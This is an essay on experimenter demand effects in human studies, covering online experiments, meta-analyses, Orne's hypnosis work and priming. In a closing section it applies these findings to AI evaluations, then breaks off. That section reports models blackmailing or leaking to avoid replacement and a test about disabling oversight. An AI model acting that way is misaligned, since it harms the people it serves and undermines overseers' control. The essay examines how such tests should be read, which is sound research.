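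This contradicts the earlier result less than the paper's title suggests. In the economists' version, the "more" cue raised giving by 0.26 SD compared with no cue, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.41. The two intervals overlap a good deal. Averaging the two estimates, with more weight on the more precise one, gives about 0.2 SD (0.09 to 0.32). That may be somewhat too high, because Woodley and his colleagues picked the game for its clear effect the first time, and luck tends to inflate results chosen that way. But the new experiment does little to show that people ignore the cue in this game. The gap between its "more" and "less" groups, which is what the economists measured, only narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.058).

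In the second experiment, participants imagined being a vet who infects animals with deadly diseases to develop cures, and decided whether to quit. Of those told that the researchers expected people to be more likely to quit, 85% thought the hypothesis was that most participants would quit, compared with 61% of those given no cue and 32% of those told that the researchers expected the reverse. The shares who chose to quit were 58%, 55% and 53%, respectively. Compared with no cue, the two cues changed the decision by 0.07 SD (−0.12 to 0.27) and −0.04 SD (−0.23 to 0.15).

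The third experiment was the most like a psychology study in which critics might suspect demand. Liberals and conservatives rated how warmly they felt towards the average person on their own side, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then watched 16 flashes of a small picture, each lasting about one sixtieth of a second, and rated their warmth again. The researchers told one group that the flashes were designed to increase warmth, another that they were designed to decrease it, and a third that they were designed not to affect it.

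This was true in a way. The flashes showed liberals Barack Obama and conservatives John McCain, smiling, frowning or looking neutral, but they were so short that hardly anyone could have seen the pictures. Only 4% of participants later picked out the right picture from 15, which is no better than guessing. Any change in warmth would therefore almost certainly be a demand effect rather than a response to the pictures.

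Average warmth hardly changed, moving by 0.04 points in the "increase" group, −0.19 in the "decrease" group and 0.14 in the third group. Compared with the third group, the effect was −0.02 SD (−0.23 to 0.18) in the "increase" group and −0.07 SD (−0.28 to 0.13) in the "decrease" group. The cue did affect participants' beliefs about the hypothesis. In the "increase" group, 60% said the researchers expected more warmth, compared with 31% of the group told to expect no effect.

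Two features of this experiment may have made a demand effect less likely. Participants had given a rating only a minute or so earlier, and most of them probably just repeated it. Also, between 65% and 75% of each group thought the pictures would have no effect on the average person. A participant who knew the researcher expected the pictures to change people's politics, but didn't believe they could, would know she was making it up if she shifted her rating. By contrast, the student listening to Barber's *Adagio* expects sad music to make people sad and can let that happen.

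Telling participants a hypothesis can also lead them to suspect the real one. When asked to pick the study's purpose from a list, 18% of the "increase" group and 24% of the "decrease" group correctly answered that it was to test whether experimenters' expectations influence participants. A participant who suspects this and wants to be a good subject could go along with the stated hypothesis to help, or ignore it to show that she thinks for herself. But Woodley and colleagues found no sign that participants who identified the real purpose responded differently to the cues.

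### A wider spread

An average of zero could also result from people moving in opposite directions, which would make the scores more spread out. Woodley and colleagues checked for this in an unplanned analysis of the third experiment. The spread was about the same in the group told that the pictures would increase warmth as in the group told to expect no effect. In the group told that the pictures would decrease warmth, the SD of the change in warmth was 48% larger (6.57 points versus 4.44), a highly significant difference.

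We would expect that if some participants reported less warmth to help the researchers and others reported more in protest. People may well object to an attempt to turn them against their own side. The researchers looked for these two groups using statistical models that divide participants into hidden classes, but found no such groups. They concluded that there was no evidence that compliance and resistance were cancelling out.

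The wider spread remains unexplained, but a few people could have caused it. The variance of the scores rose by about 23.5 (6.57² − 4.44²). That could happen if just 13 people, or 5% of the group, changed their rating by about 22 points, half of them up and half down. They could have been a mix of loyal partisans and good subjects, or people who clicked carelessly the second time, since a slip on a 101-point scale can be large. A few extreme scores can also make a difference in spread look more significant than it is.

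Demand cues also don't seem to regularly widen the spread of responses. In the economists' dictator game, the appendix reports an SD of 0.22 of the dollar with the weak "more" cue, and 0.23 with both the "less" cue and no cue. Another experiment with a "decrease" cue on a political topic could settle whether the result was due to chance, particularly if the researchers asked participants beforehand how strongly they identified with their side.

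### The effect of the cue and the effect of knowing

Across the three experiments, Woodley and colleagues estimated that the positive cue changed behaviour by 0.07 SD (−0.05 to 0.17) and the negative cue by −0.05 SD (−0.16 to 0.06). Their tests also ruled out an average effect as large as 0.20 SD in either direction. This is a stronger claim than that the effects were not significant, and it is probably right for experienced online participants who read a one-sentence cue like these. The 0.20 bound is slightly below the pooled estimate of 0.21 that Coles and colleagues found in mostly in-person studies. But it applies to the average of three quite different tasks, and in the dictator game alone the interval extends to 0.31.

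The effect of knowing the hypothesis can also exceed a bound on the effect of the cue, because the cue changes only some participants' beliefs. In the dictator game, the "more" cue raised the share of participants who reported the stated hypothesis from 14% to 57%, so it changed the answers of 43% of the group. The rest would have given that answer anyway or didn't give it even after reading the cue. If the cue can influence people only by changing what they think the hypothesis is, all of the extra giving must have come from that 43%. An average shift of 0.13 SD across the whole group is then an average shift of 0.13 / 0.43, or about 0.3 SD, among them.

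Dividing the ends of the confidence interval by 0.43 in the same way gives a range from about −0.1 to 0.7 SD. Woodley and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it uses only figures they report. It gives the following results for the positive cue in all three experiments.

| Experiment | People whose belief changed | Effect of the cue (SD) | Effect per changed belief (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
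| Dictator game | 43% | 0.13 (−0.04 to 0.31) | 0.3 (−0.1 to 0.7) |
| Vet's dilemma | 24% | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.27) | 0.3 (−0.5 to 1.1) |
| Flashing pictures | 29% | −0.02 (−0.23 to 0.18) | −0.1 (−0.8 to 0.6) |

If the effect per changed belief is the same in each task, which is doubtful, the three tasks together suggest an effect of about 0.2 SD, with a range from −0.1 to 0.5. The experiments therefore rule out an average shift of 0.2 SD from reading the cue, but not a shift of 0.4 SD from learning the hypothesis. According to the published account, participants knew the hypothesis and this "did not alter" their choices. The data are compatible with that, but also with a moderately strong link between knowing the hypothesis and behaving differently.

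The calculation assumes that the change in belief was exactly 43 points, but that figure has sampling error, so the true ranges are a little wider. It also assumes that the cue did not turn anyone against the hypothesis it stated.

A bigger problem is that the question about beliefs did not fully match the cue. The experimenters told participants that people would give more than they normally would, but asked them whether people would send a large share or a small one. A participant could believe the cue completely and still answer "small", because 30 cents is more than 20 but isn't a large share of a dollar. If everyone who didn't already hold the belief had adopted it, the change in beliefs would be 86 points instead of 43, and the effect per person would be about 0.15 SD (−0.05 to 0.36).

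The error could equally go the other way. Participants were asked to name a hypothesis after they had divided the money, so some may have hardly noticed the cue while choosing and remembered it only when asked. If only 20% had the hypothesis in mind when they chose, the effect for each of them would be about 0.65 SD. Asking about beliefs before the choice would avoid this problem, but the question would then be a demand cue itself.

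The assumption that the cue works only through belief is the least secure. "We expect that participants will give more" might tell someone that giving more is normal or polite, and she might then give more regardless of what the researchers hope to find. The assumption clearly fails in the economists' trust game, where the strong cue shifted the money returned by about 1 SD and reported beliefs by 17 points. The same division would give about 6 SD for each person whose belief changed, which is too large to be an effect of knowing the hypothesis, so people were responding to the request. The weak cue makes no request, so the problem should be less serious there, but if some of the 0.13 SD came from politeness or a sense of what is normal, the effect of knowing the hypothesis is smaller than 0.3.

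Even the largest estimates in the range limit how much of a result a critic can attribute to demand from participants who guess the hypothesis correctly. Suppose learning the hypothesis shifts people by 0.7 SD in a study like the dictator game. If 15% of the treatment group know it and the control group are unaffected, the result grows by about 0.1 SD. To produce an entire 0.5 SD effect this way, about 70% of the treatment group would have to know the hypothesis. If people in the control group also knew it and shifted the other way, about 35% of each group would be enough.

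## Meta-analysis and systematic review of demand effects

Experiments that tell participants the hypothesis have produced anything from no detectable effect to a gap of 0.6 SD. A meta-analysis combines many such studies to estimate the average effect and how much the effect varies. Psychologists went decades without one, although they often worry about demand effects. For *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley and his colleagues searched a set of leading journals and found 592 papers that mention demand effects.

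In *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, Nicholas Coles and two colleagues pooled 252 effect sizes from 52 studies in which researchers varied what they told participants about the hypothesis. On average, this information moved responses towards the hypothesis by *g* = 0.21. At that size, a randomly chosen person who got the information would respond more in line with the hypothesis than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if it had no effect.

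The 95% confidence interval in the preprint is 0.12 to 0.31. Coles (2025) announced the published version in August, and Woodley and colleagues give its interval as 0.12 to 0.30, a difference too small to matter.

### Five effects from the same study

The 52 studies supplied nearly five effect sizes each on average, since a study might measure several outcomes or try the same cue on several tasks. Effects from the same study aren't independent. If one experimenter was unusually likeable, all the effects from her study may be large, and a simple average would count her influence once for each effect.

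Coles and his colleagues therefore used a three-level model. It treats each observed effect as a sum:

*g*ᵢⱼ = μ + *u*ⱼ + *w*ᵢⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall average, *u*ⱼ is how far study *j*'s average lies from μ, *w*ᵢⱼ is how far effect *i* lies from its study's average, and *e*ᵢⱼ is sampling error, the chance variation due to who happened to take part. The estimated SD is 0.28 for *u* and 0.18 for *w*. About 70% of the real variation is therefore between studies, and the rest is between effects within the same study.

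Separating the levels rightly increases the uncertainty around the average. Leaving sampling error aside, 252 independent effects with this much variation would give the average a standard error of about 0.02. Grouping them into 52 studies of equal size raises it to about 0.04. Researchers often handle dependence between effects badly. *What can we learn from 1000 meta analyses across 10 different disciplines* (2025) lists dependence in the data as one of four areas where meta-analyses need to improve.

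### A quarter of effects in the wrong direction

The confidence interval shows the uncertainty about the average effect, and it would shrink if researchers ran more studies. A prediction interval is the range in which the true effect in a new, similar study would probably fall. It would stay wide however many studies there were, because the true effect of cues varies between settings. Coles and his colleagues estimated a prediction interval of −0.46 to 0.89, which runs from a moderate shift away from the hypothesis to a large shift towards it.

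The interval is easy to rebuild approximately. The two kinds of variation combine to an SD of

√(0.28² + 0.18²) ≈ 0.33.

If the effects are normally distributed, 95% of them lie within 1.96 SDs (0.65) of the average of 0.21, or between −0.44 and 0.86. Allowing for uncertainty about the average widens this range to almost exactly the published interval.

The same two numbers give a rough idea of how often a cue has an effect of a given size.

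| True effect of the cue (SD) | Share of effects |
|---|---|
| Below −0.2 | 11% |
| −0.2 to 0 | 16% |
| 0 to 0.2 | 22% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 32% |
| Above 0.5 | 19% |

So in about a quarter of cases, a cue should make participants less likely to respond as the hypothesis predicts. Each effect is a group average, so it doesn't follow that a quarter of participants are negativistic. Some groups that hardly moved may also have contained people who shifted in opposite directions. The shares also depend on assuming a normal distribution, which is convenient but probably least accurate for extreme values.

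### How a cue can create or hide a result

Suppose a researcher compares 100 people who received a treatment with 100 who didn't, and the treatment has no effect. She has a 2.5% chance of finding a significant effect in the direction she predicted. If the treated group also picks up a cue that shifts its responses by 0.21 SD in that direction, the chance of this false positive rises to about 32%.

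A cue can produce a false negative if it leads participants to act against the hypothesis. If the treatment shifts responses by 0.4 SD, the same study has an 81% chance of detecting the effect. If the treated participants' reaction against the hypothesis offsets 0.2 SD of that shift, the chance falls to 29%. Cues can also distort the size of a real effect, making 0.4 SD look like 0.6 in one study and 0.2 in another. Coles and colleagues conclude that demand characteristics can cause all of these errors, and they call the consequences for inference "unpredictable".

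A critic who says that a positive result "could just be demand" usually assumes that demand helps the hypothesis. That assumption is probably right, at odds of roughly three to one, but demand may instead have reduced the effect, in which case the true effect is larger than the one the researcher found.

However, these examples assume that the cue affects only the treated group. The meta-analysis measures how far a cue moves people's responses, but a cue that moves both groups equally doesn't bias the comparison between them. Mummolo and Peterson tested whether cues bias that comparison.

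In the economists' latest review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) are much less worried. They conclude that the potential impact of demand is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because they count only participants who try to please the experimenter by confirming the hypothesis, not those who defy the experimenter. The two reviews also address different questions. An effect that is small on average can still be large in the particular study a critic is worried about, and the variation Coles and his colleagues found is a good reason not to assume that it is small there.

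### Where the effects are larger

According to Woodley and colleagues' summary of the meta-analysis, demand effects were smaller online than in person. They were also larger in between-subjects designs, where different participants received different cues, than in within-subjects designs, where the same participants received more than one.

The first difference would make sense if people comply to please somebody they have met. Woodley and his colleagues suggest that online participants feel little incentive to help because they are anonymous and have no rapport with the experimenter. But online participants may also skim the instructions, as many of Mummolo and Peterson's Qualtrics respondents seem to have done. Studies were not randomly assigned to be online, so they probably differ in other ways too. Online studies are mostly newer, and their cues are usually a line or two of text.

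A better test is to give the same cue in the laboratory and online. Winichakul and colleagues did this with the "do us a favor" request and found only small, inconsistent effects in both settings. If the experimenter's presence mattered most, the effects should have been clearly larger in the laboratory. This is only one team's work on four economic tasks, but it makes the motivational explanation less convincing.

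The second difference is more surprising, because researchers tend to avoid within-subjects designs for fear that participants will work out what is being tested. One possible explanation is that a participant who hears two different predictions, rather than one, notices the contradiction and stops trusting either. She may also remember her first answer and want to be consistent. However, most of the people who played de Quidt and colleagues' games twice changed their choice as requested.

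Neither pattern identifies the mechanism, and Coles and colleagues end by calling for further tests of the proposed mechanisms. One test could be based on Rosnow and Rosenthal's account, in which cues affect participants only if they are receptive, motivated and able to comply. Researchers could describe each study to people who hadn't taken part and ask how much they would want to help, whether they could adjust their responses and whether they would believe the stated hypothesis. If the account is right, cues should have larger effects in studies that get higher ratings.

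A null result from such a test would be hard to interpret. People may be bad at imagining what they would want in a laboratory, and a study's average rating hides the difference between participants who would help and those who would rebel. With 52 studies, a correlation would have to be about 0.38 for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it, even if they knew every effect size exactly.

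### Seven studies outside the laboratory

The meta-analysis pools mostly in-person studies of students. McCambridge, de Bruin and Witton (2012), in *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings*, looked for evidence about what people do in ordinary life, such as how much they eat or drink. They limited the review to studies that followed people over time, measured behaviour under participants' own control and specifically aimed to evaluate demand characteristics. Their search returned 3,505 references, and they read 176 in full. Only seven studies qualified, and only one was an experiment.

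The two oldest studies examined how people react to knowing they are being studied. Workers in an American furniture factory briefly became more productive after they learned that research was going on, but the study reported no statistical tests. In a corrections unit, researchers told 14 young offenders that they were being observed on and off throughout the day. Three of the four recorded behaviours changed, and two of the changes partly persisted after the offenders heard that the study was over. All of these changes could occur without participants having any idea of the hypothesis.

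Another study asked 12 adolescents with diabetes to report their blood sugar honestly and anonymously. A week later, they reported higher readings. They may have been underreporting before to look good, as apprehensive subjects do, or their blood sugar may actually have risen.

In the only experiment, one group heard in a ten-minute lecture that eating in response to bad moods is associated with obesity, while the other group was told nothing. Participants then kept food diaries for five days. Those with a higher body mass reported more of this kind of eating if they had heard the lecture. The published report leaves out whether the groups differed overall, and a difference that depends on body mass can easily appear by chance.

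The three most recent studies were parts of larger trials, and none found a demand effect. In one, students in a trial meant to reduce drinking got a phone call two weeks after their last assessment, apparently for an unrelated survey about parties at football games. The survey asked about alcohol in the same way as the trial had. Students who had understated their drinking to please the trial's researchers would have had less reason to do so on the phone, but the two sets of answers didn't differ. The students might still have understated their drinking both times, since people can be embarrassed about it whoever asks.

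The last two studies are the most relevant to whether guessers behave differently, because the researchers asked participants what they thought the study was for. Both were trials of ways to get British students to eat more fruit and vegetables. In the larger one, the researchers classed 58 of 425 participants (14%) as aware of the aims. Awareness was unrelated to participants' reported fruit and vegetable intake, and the researchers concluded that demand didn't explain the reported increase.

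That conclusion is stronger than the data support. A comparison of 58 people with 367 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.4 SD or more, so a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 SD would probably have gone undetected. The trial also had six arms, with only about ten aware participants in each, far too few to show whether awareness exaggerated the effect of any one intervention.

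McCambridge and colleagues found the evidence too varied and too weak to combine. The studies used "demand characteristics" to cover workers who knew research was taking place, adolescents who had permission to be honest, and students who had worked out what a trial was for. In some studies the concern was that people had changed what they did, and in others only that they had changed what they reported.

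For this reason, they proposed that researchers abandon unqualified use of the term "demand characteristics", "at least outside the laboratory". They still expected research on participants' expectations to be important, but wanted researchers to specify which cue or belief they meant. That seems reasonable, because a critic who says only that a diet trial suffers from "demand characteristics" hasn't said whether participants ate differently or filled in the form differently, and a researcher would need to know which to check the claim.

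### Being told and guessing

McCambridge and his colleagues excluded studies that openly instructed people to change their behaviour, because they considered such an instruction an intervention. A similar concern applies to the meta-analysis, since every effect in it comes from a cue that a researcher deliberately gave. The average of 0.21 therefore measures the effect of being told a hypothesis, and participants who work out the hypothesis on their own may behave differently.

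A participant who guesses the hypothesis herself may be less affected than one given a cue, because nobody has asked her for anything. She could also be more affected, because she certainly has a belief about the hypothesis, whereas a cue changes only some people's beliefs. If Orne was right that obvious cues can backfire, some of the effects that ran against the hypothesis may be reactions to being told it so bluntly. A participant who guessed it was not told, so she would not have that reaction.

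Subtracting 0.21 from published results as a standard correction would therefore be a mistake. If the cues in the pooled studies changed the beliefs of half the people who received them, and worked only through those beliefs, then each changed belief would have shifted responses by 0.42 SD. In a study where 15% of the treated group guess the hypothesis unaided and react just as strongly, the group average would shift by only 0.06 SD. Subtracting 0.21 would remove more than three times that amount.

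## Evidence that cues change responses without a correct guess

When guessers and non-guessers behave alike, researchers often conclude that demand didn't affect their results, as they did in the larger diet trial. That follows only if cues affect responses only through correct guesses. The hypothesis in the asthma study was about attention, not mood. Suppose every participant realises that the sad music is meant to make her sad, and this lowers reported mood by 0.3 SD. If 15% also work out the hypothesis about attention, guessers and non-guessers will report the same mood, even though demand has lowered it by 0.3 SD in both groups.

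Or suppose only 60% of participants, including all the guessers, realise what the music is for. The average mood then falls by 0.18 SD. If the researchers drop the guessers, the rest still show a demand effect of 0.16 SD. Telling some participants the hypothesis about attention wouldn't reveal the problem either, because those who aren't told hear the same music.

Cues can also change responses by prompting a wrong guess. *Hypnosis, Motivation, and the Ecological Validity of the Psychological Experiment* (Orne, 1970) describes a study in which Lucy Turner and Richard Solomon gave people a warning signal ten seconds before a very painful shock to the ankle. Participants could avoid the shock by moving a control, but many sat through shock after shock over several sessions because they had concluded that the study tested how much pain they could stand. Participants who were told they could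 do something about the shocks learned to avoid them fairly easily. A researcher who checked only for correct guesses would have classed the first group as unaware and mistaken them for slow learners.

### Pretending to be hypnotised

Orne suspected that people under hypnosis behave however they think hypnotised people behave. To test this, he gave two sections of a college class the same lecture and demonstration. In one section only, he also showed that the volunteers' dominant hands stayed wherever he put them, and said, falsely, that this was typical. He had planted the behaviour in the volunteers beforehand by hypnotic suggestion. About a month later he hypnotised students from both sections, and only those who had seen the extra demonstration showed the effect. They could do so without knowing Orne's hypothesis, because they only needed to believe that hypnotised people's hands behave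 this way.

Orne then repeated a study of whether coins look bigger to poor people. The experimenter hypnotised participants, told them at one point that they had grown up poor and at another that they had grown up rich, and asked them to judge the size of coins each time. They gave larger estimates when "poor". They typically said they didn't know what the study was about, but they explained the theory when Orne pressed them. One participant thought instead that poor students would try harder and be more accurate, and his own estimates were more accurate when he was "poor". Orne still couldn't tell whether these ideas had shaped the estimates or whether the participants had worked them out afterwards.

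Orne needed people who received the same cues without being hypnotised. His first attempts to have people simulate hypnosis failed because they knew that he knew they were pretending. After a few minutes they would smile sheepishly and ask whether they were doing all right. So a colleague told people who had repeatedly failed to enter hypnosis to fool Orne, who wouldn't know which participants were simulating. The colleague added that Orne would stop the session if he caught on, so they could assume they were succeeding as long as it continued. Even experienced hypnotists could identify these simulators no better than chance. In the coin study, simulators and hypnotised participants produced identical results.

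Orne called such comparisons quasi-controls. He used a simpler version, the pre-experimental inquiry, to study sensory deprivation. Published studies typically reported hallucinations about two-thirds of the way through the session, whether it lasted eight hours or three weeks, which is hard to explain by the lack of stimulation alone. People who only imagined taking part gave answers remarkably similar to the published reports.

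These results show that the cues were enough to convey the expected response. The simulators in the coin study had no hypnotic experience of being poor, so they must have used the procedure and common sense to work out what a hypnotised person would do. The results don't show that the hypnotised participants did the same. Orne compares a simulator to a patient who fools a surgeon by faking back pain, which doesn't show that other patients are faking.

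Simulators may also notice more than ordinary participants do, because working out the expected response is their whole task. In another experiment, the hypnotist left the room during a fake power cut. Five of the six simulators went on pretending to be hypnotised until he returned half an hour later. They had realised the power cut was fake, and explained that they were on guard against being fooled because they had been told to fool the experimenter. Only one of the hypnotised participants was suspicious.

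Orne got a more informative result when he made the power cut more convincing by turning off all the lights and machines and removing an obvious one-way mirror. This time five of the six simulators stopped pretending as soon as he left, while the hypnotised participants again took a considerable time to rouse themselves. The evidence is weak because so few people took part, but it is hard to attribute the hypnotised participants' behaviour to a wish to perform for someone they believed had gone.

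### Feeling what the situation calls for

Orne didn't think most real participants were pretending. When he suggested that there was a picture on the wall, hypnotised people and simulators both pointed to a spot. Simulators could explain why they had chosen it, but hypnotised people just insisted the picture was there. Orne and Scheibe (1964) drew a similar conclusion from their isolation study, in which some participants got a panic button. People in that group reported that the walls were wavering or that objects on the desk were moving. Orne and Scheibe thought the cues had made these people genuinely uncomfortable. However, the experimenter who judged their behaviour knew which group each person was in, and one control was also upset enough to leave early.

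More recent work on phenomenological control tests this idea. Lush, Scott and colleagues (2021) report in *The phenomenological control scale* that people have stable differences in how well they can produce feelings to fit their expectations. Researchers measure this ability by suggesting, for instance, that a person can taste something that isn't there, and recording how strongly the person experiences it. If the same ability produces an effect in an experiment, people who respond strongly to such suggestions should show a larger effect.

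In *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia*, Lush, Botan and colleagues (2020) studied the rubber hand illusion in 353 people, who also took a hypnotisability test. In this illusion, the experimenter hides a participant's hand and strokes it with a brush while stroking a visible rubber hand in time with it. Many people say that the rubber hand starts to feel like their own, and their estimates of the hidden hand's position drift. In separate samples of 404 and 154 people, the researchers also studied mirror synaesthesia, in which watching somebody else in pain or being touched makes the observer feel something similar.

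| Response | Correlation with hypnotisability (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Reported ownership and location of the rubber hand | 0.26 (0.16 to 0.37) |
| Visual hallucinations during the rubber hand procedure | 0.31 (0.21 to 0.43) |
| Drift in the judged position of the hidden hand | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.22) |
| Pain while watching someone in pain | 0.26 (0.17 to 0.35) |
| Touch while watching someone being touched | 0.19 (0.04 to 0.34) |

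A correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation between people. But Lush and colleagues point out that single items on hypnosis tests correlate about as weakly with the whole test, and those items certainly measure responses to suggestion. We would expect these correlations if the rubber hand illusion were entirely a response to suggestion, but also if suggestion only made some people exaggerate or enhance an illusion that has another cause.

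For a planned causal test, the team told some participants to expect the illusion when the brushes moved in time and others to expect it when the brushes moved out of time. These instructions had no clear effect on what participants expected, so the test couldn't go ahead.

The dispute that followed is largely about the condition with the brushes out of time, which researchers usually treat as a control for suggestion. They argue that a suggestible participant should report the illusion in both conditions, so any difference must come from the way the brain combines sight and touch. Lush and colleagues reply that this works only if participants expect the same thing in both conditions. On a scale from −3 to 3, people given no information rated their expectation of the illusion at an average of 0.7 with the brushes in time and −0.6 with the brushes out of time. Their reports of the illusion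 averaged 0.9 and −0.7, so the control may do little to rule out expectation.

If phenomenological control turned those expectations into feelings, though, more hypnotisable people should have shown a larger difference between the two conditions. In the group given no information, the estimated increase per point on the five-point hypnotisability scale was almost exactly zero, with an interval from −0.46 to 0.46. Even at the top of that interval, hypnotisability would account for only about 0.7 points of the 1.6-point difference for a participant with the average score of 1.6, assuming a linear relationship. The rest, more than half of the difference, could be a real sensory illusion, but it could also include faking, which a hypnotisability test isn't designed to detect.

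The researchers had planned to analyse this difference and turned to the correlations in the table only afterwards. They defend the change by noting that the 20 most cited papers on the illusion all used participants' reports from the condition in which the brushes moved in time, not the difference.

In response, Ehrsson, Fotopoulou and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion* and argued that the data fit an illusion driven mainly by how the brain combines information from different senses. Lush and Seth (2022) replied that reports of the illusion are likely to be driven "at least partially" by phenomenological control. These claims are compatible, since an effect can be mainly sensory and partly due to suggestion.

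*Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion* adds that an average score of 1.6 out of 5 is low, so most participants were probably unable to hallucinate vividly. A low average doesn't undermine a correlation, and these volunteers weren't unusual, since the mirror synaesthesia samples averaged 1.7. The objection works better against the view that suggestion explains the whole illusion, because that view attributes a common experience to an ability that most people seem to have only modestly. But feeling slightly unsure which hand is yours may not require much of that ability.

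*How participants create illusory experiences to help experimenters* reports four studies, with 2,042 participants in total, that compare effects that should depend on beliefs with effects that shouldn't. The first kind included hearing sounds while watching silent images and feeling a tingling in the scalp. The second kind were two classic visual illusions. One was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads on the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to people who know they are equal. Phenomenological control accounted for much of the sounds and tingling but not for the visual illusions.

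This pattern held in the second study, which controlled for the context of the tests, and in the third, which controlled for differences in measurement. The third study matters because the scale relies on self-report, so somebody who readily agrees that she felt something will score high on it and also report more tingling, whether or not she felt anything. In the fourth study, the researchers directly suggested changes in the sounds and tingling, and people with high scores changed their reports accordingly. This provides the causal evidence that the rubber hand study lacked, but it shows that people can respond to an explicit suggestion, not that they had responded to implicit ones in the ordinary procedure. The visual illusions also limit the argument, because they show that phenomenological control can't be used to explain just any result.

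### Slow experimenters

Participants in these studies could at least tell what they were supposed to feel. It is doubtful that participants knew what was expected of them in the experiments behind a well-known dispute about walking speed. In 1996, Bargh, Chen and Burrows reported that people walked more slowly down the corridor after unscrambling sentences containing words about old age, apparently without noticing any connection.

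Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated this experiment with 120 Belgian students, twice the original number, and timed them with hidden infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch. The experimenters didn't know what to expect or which students had seen words about old age. Those students took 6.27 seconds to walk the corridor and the others took 6.39, not a significant difference.

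In a second experiment, ten experimenters tested five students each and knew which of them had seen the words. The researchers spent an hour persuading half the experimenters that the words would slow people down, and the other half that the words would speed people up. Each experimenter's first participant was a confederate who behaved as predicted.

| What experimenters expected of students who saw the words | Timing method | Saw the words | Didn't see the words |
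|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Infrared | 6.95 s | 6.52 s |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 s | 6.73 s |
| Faster walking | Infrared | 6.07 s | 6.01 s |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 s | 6.43 s |

The sensors showed that the words slowed students down only when the experimenter expected them to. The words made students faster only according to the stopwatch. Experimenters who expected speed had timed people inaccurately, so part of the apparent effect of their expectations was timing error. Corneille and Lush summarise the result as participants walking slower or faster depending on what the experimenter expected of the words, but the sensors showed only the slowing.

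The sensor result is also less certain than it looks. The words added 0.43 seconds in one half of the experiment and 0.06 in the other. If the groups were about equal in size, the published figures imply a standard error of roughly 0.2 seconds for the 0.37-second difference between these effects, so the difference falls just short of statistical significance. Each side also had only five experimenters, and some of them may simply have been slower or more solemn than others.

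There was a larger difference among the students who never saw the words. They took about half a second longer if their experimenter had learned to expect slowness. The words can't explain this, and the experimenters had no reason to want it, since their hypothesis was about the other students. *Low Hopes, High Expectations* (Klein et al., 2012) notes that experimenters' expectations can affect participants without their consciously inferring the hypothesis. Participants may, for example, unconsciously mimic an experimenter's behaviour. If an experimenter who is thinking about slowness moves and talks slowly, everybody she tests may slow down a little.

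The students had some awareness of what was happening. In both experiments, those who had seen the words picked a photograph of an elderly person out of four pictures more often than chance would predict. In the second experiment, those who walked more slowly tended to say they had walked slower than usual. But 95% of the students who had seen the words in that experiment said they saw no link between the sentences and their walking. Some may have been hiding a suspicion, as participants do in such interviews, but probably few had guessed that a language test was about their walking speed.

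### A narrower belief

Orne and Frederick Evans found that people could recognise the response an experimenter expected without knowing the hypothesis. They asked participants to pick up a poisonous snake with their bare hands, take a coin out of fuming acid, and throw the acid at an assistant. Earlier researchers had taken such acts as evidence that hypnosis can compel people to do dangerous things. Five of six hypnotised participants did all three, but so did all six participants who were pretending to be hypnotised. People recruited from the corridors refused when the experimenter asked whether they would do these things, but complied when he made it clear that he expected them to. They had concluded that the tasks must be safe, although only one had any idea what made them safe. Their compliance didn't support the hypothesis about hypnosis, because they hadn't been hypnotised.

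A defender of the usual account could reply that these people did act on a belief about the study. Participants in the snake study believed that the experimenter expected them to pick up the snake and wouldn't let it bite them. The students with the stiff hands believed something about hypnosis, and people who feel a rubber hand as their own may believe that they are supposed to. On this view, researchers have missed the link between belief and behaviour because they ask participants what the study was testing, when they should ask what participants thought would happen to them.

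This seems right about most of these cases, and Lush and colleagues' data give it some support. Participants who expected the illusion more strongly tended to report it more strongly when the brushes moved in time, with a correlation of 0.23. Their expectations had no clear relationship to how far the judged position of the hidden hand drifted.

Orne's work with Lawrence Gustafson on lie detection is harder to fit into this account. They told some participants that only psychopaths and habitual liars can beat a lie detector, so that these participants would want to be caught. They told others that highly intelligent and stable people can beat it, so that these participants would want to beat it. After a first trial, the experimenter told a random half of each group that the machine had caught them and the other half that they had beaten it. On the second trial, participants who thought they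 had got what they wanted showed weaker skin responses to the number they were hiding, which made them harder to detect. So those who wanted to be caught, and thought they had been, became less likely to be caught. Participants' beliefs affected their responses, but they weren't producing the response they thought somebody wanted.

Unconscious mimicry would involve no belief about the study. But if students only copied a slow experimenter's pace, her manner wasn't a cue to the response she expected, so it wasn't a demand characteristic in the usual sense. This makes the narrower-belief view hard to refute, because cases without a relevant belief tend not to count as demand effects.

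Asking participants what they expect to happen would still be better than asking them to name the hypothesis, but their answers need careful interpretation, since people can expect an effect because it is real. Someone about to bite a lemon correctly expects it to taste sour, but her expectation has very little to do with the taste. Similarly, some of the people who expected the rubber hand to feel like their own may have correctly predicted what they would feel.

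## What the human findings imply for demand-effect arguments about AI models

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave language models from several developers access to a fictional firm's email. In the best-known scenario, the emails implied that the firm was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. *Agentic Misalignment* reports that models from every developer resorted at least sometimes to blackmail, leaks or similar behaviour when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. A sceptic can object that the models recognised what the scenario was testing and did what it seemed to call for.

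In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Christopher Summerfield and 11 colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticise research on AI scheming, comparing it to 1970s attempts to teach apes language. Herbert Terrace hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could form sentences, but he found from recordings that Nim's trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Summerfield and his colleagues suspect that AI researchers make similar mistakes. In one scheming test they describe, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" before giving it a reason to disable an oversight mechanism.

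As a claim about demand effects, the full argument would be:

1. The test contains cues to what the researchers are looking for.
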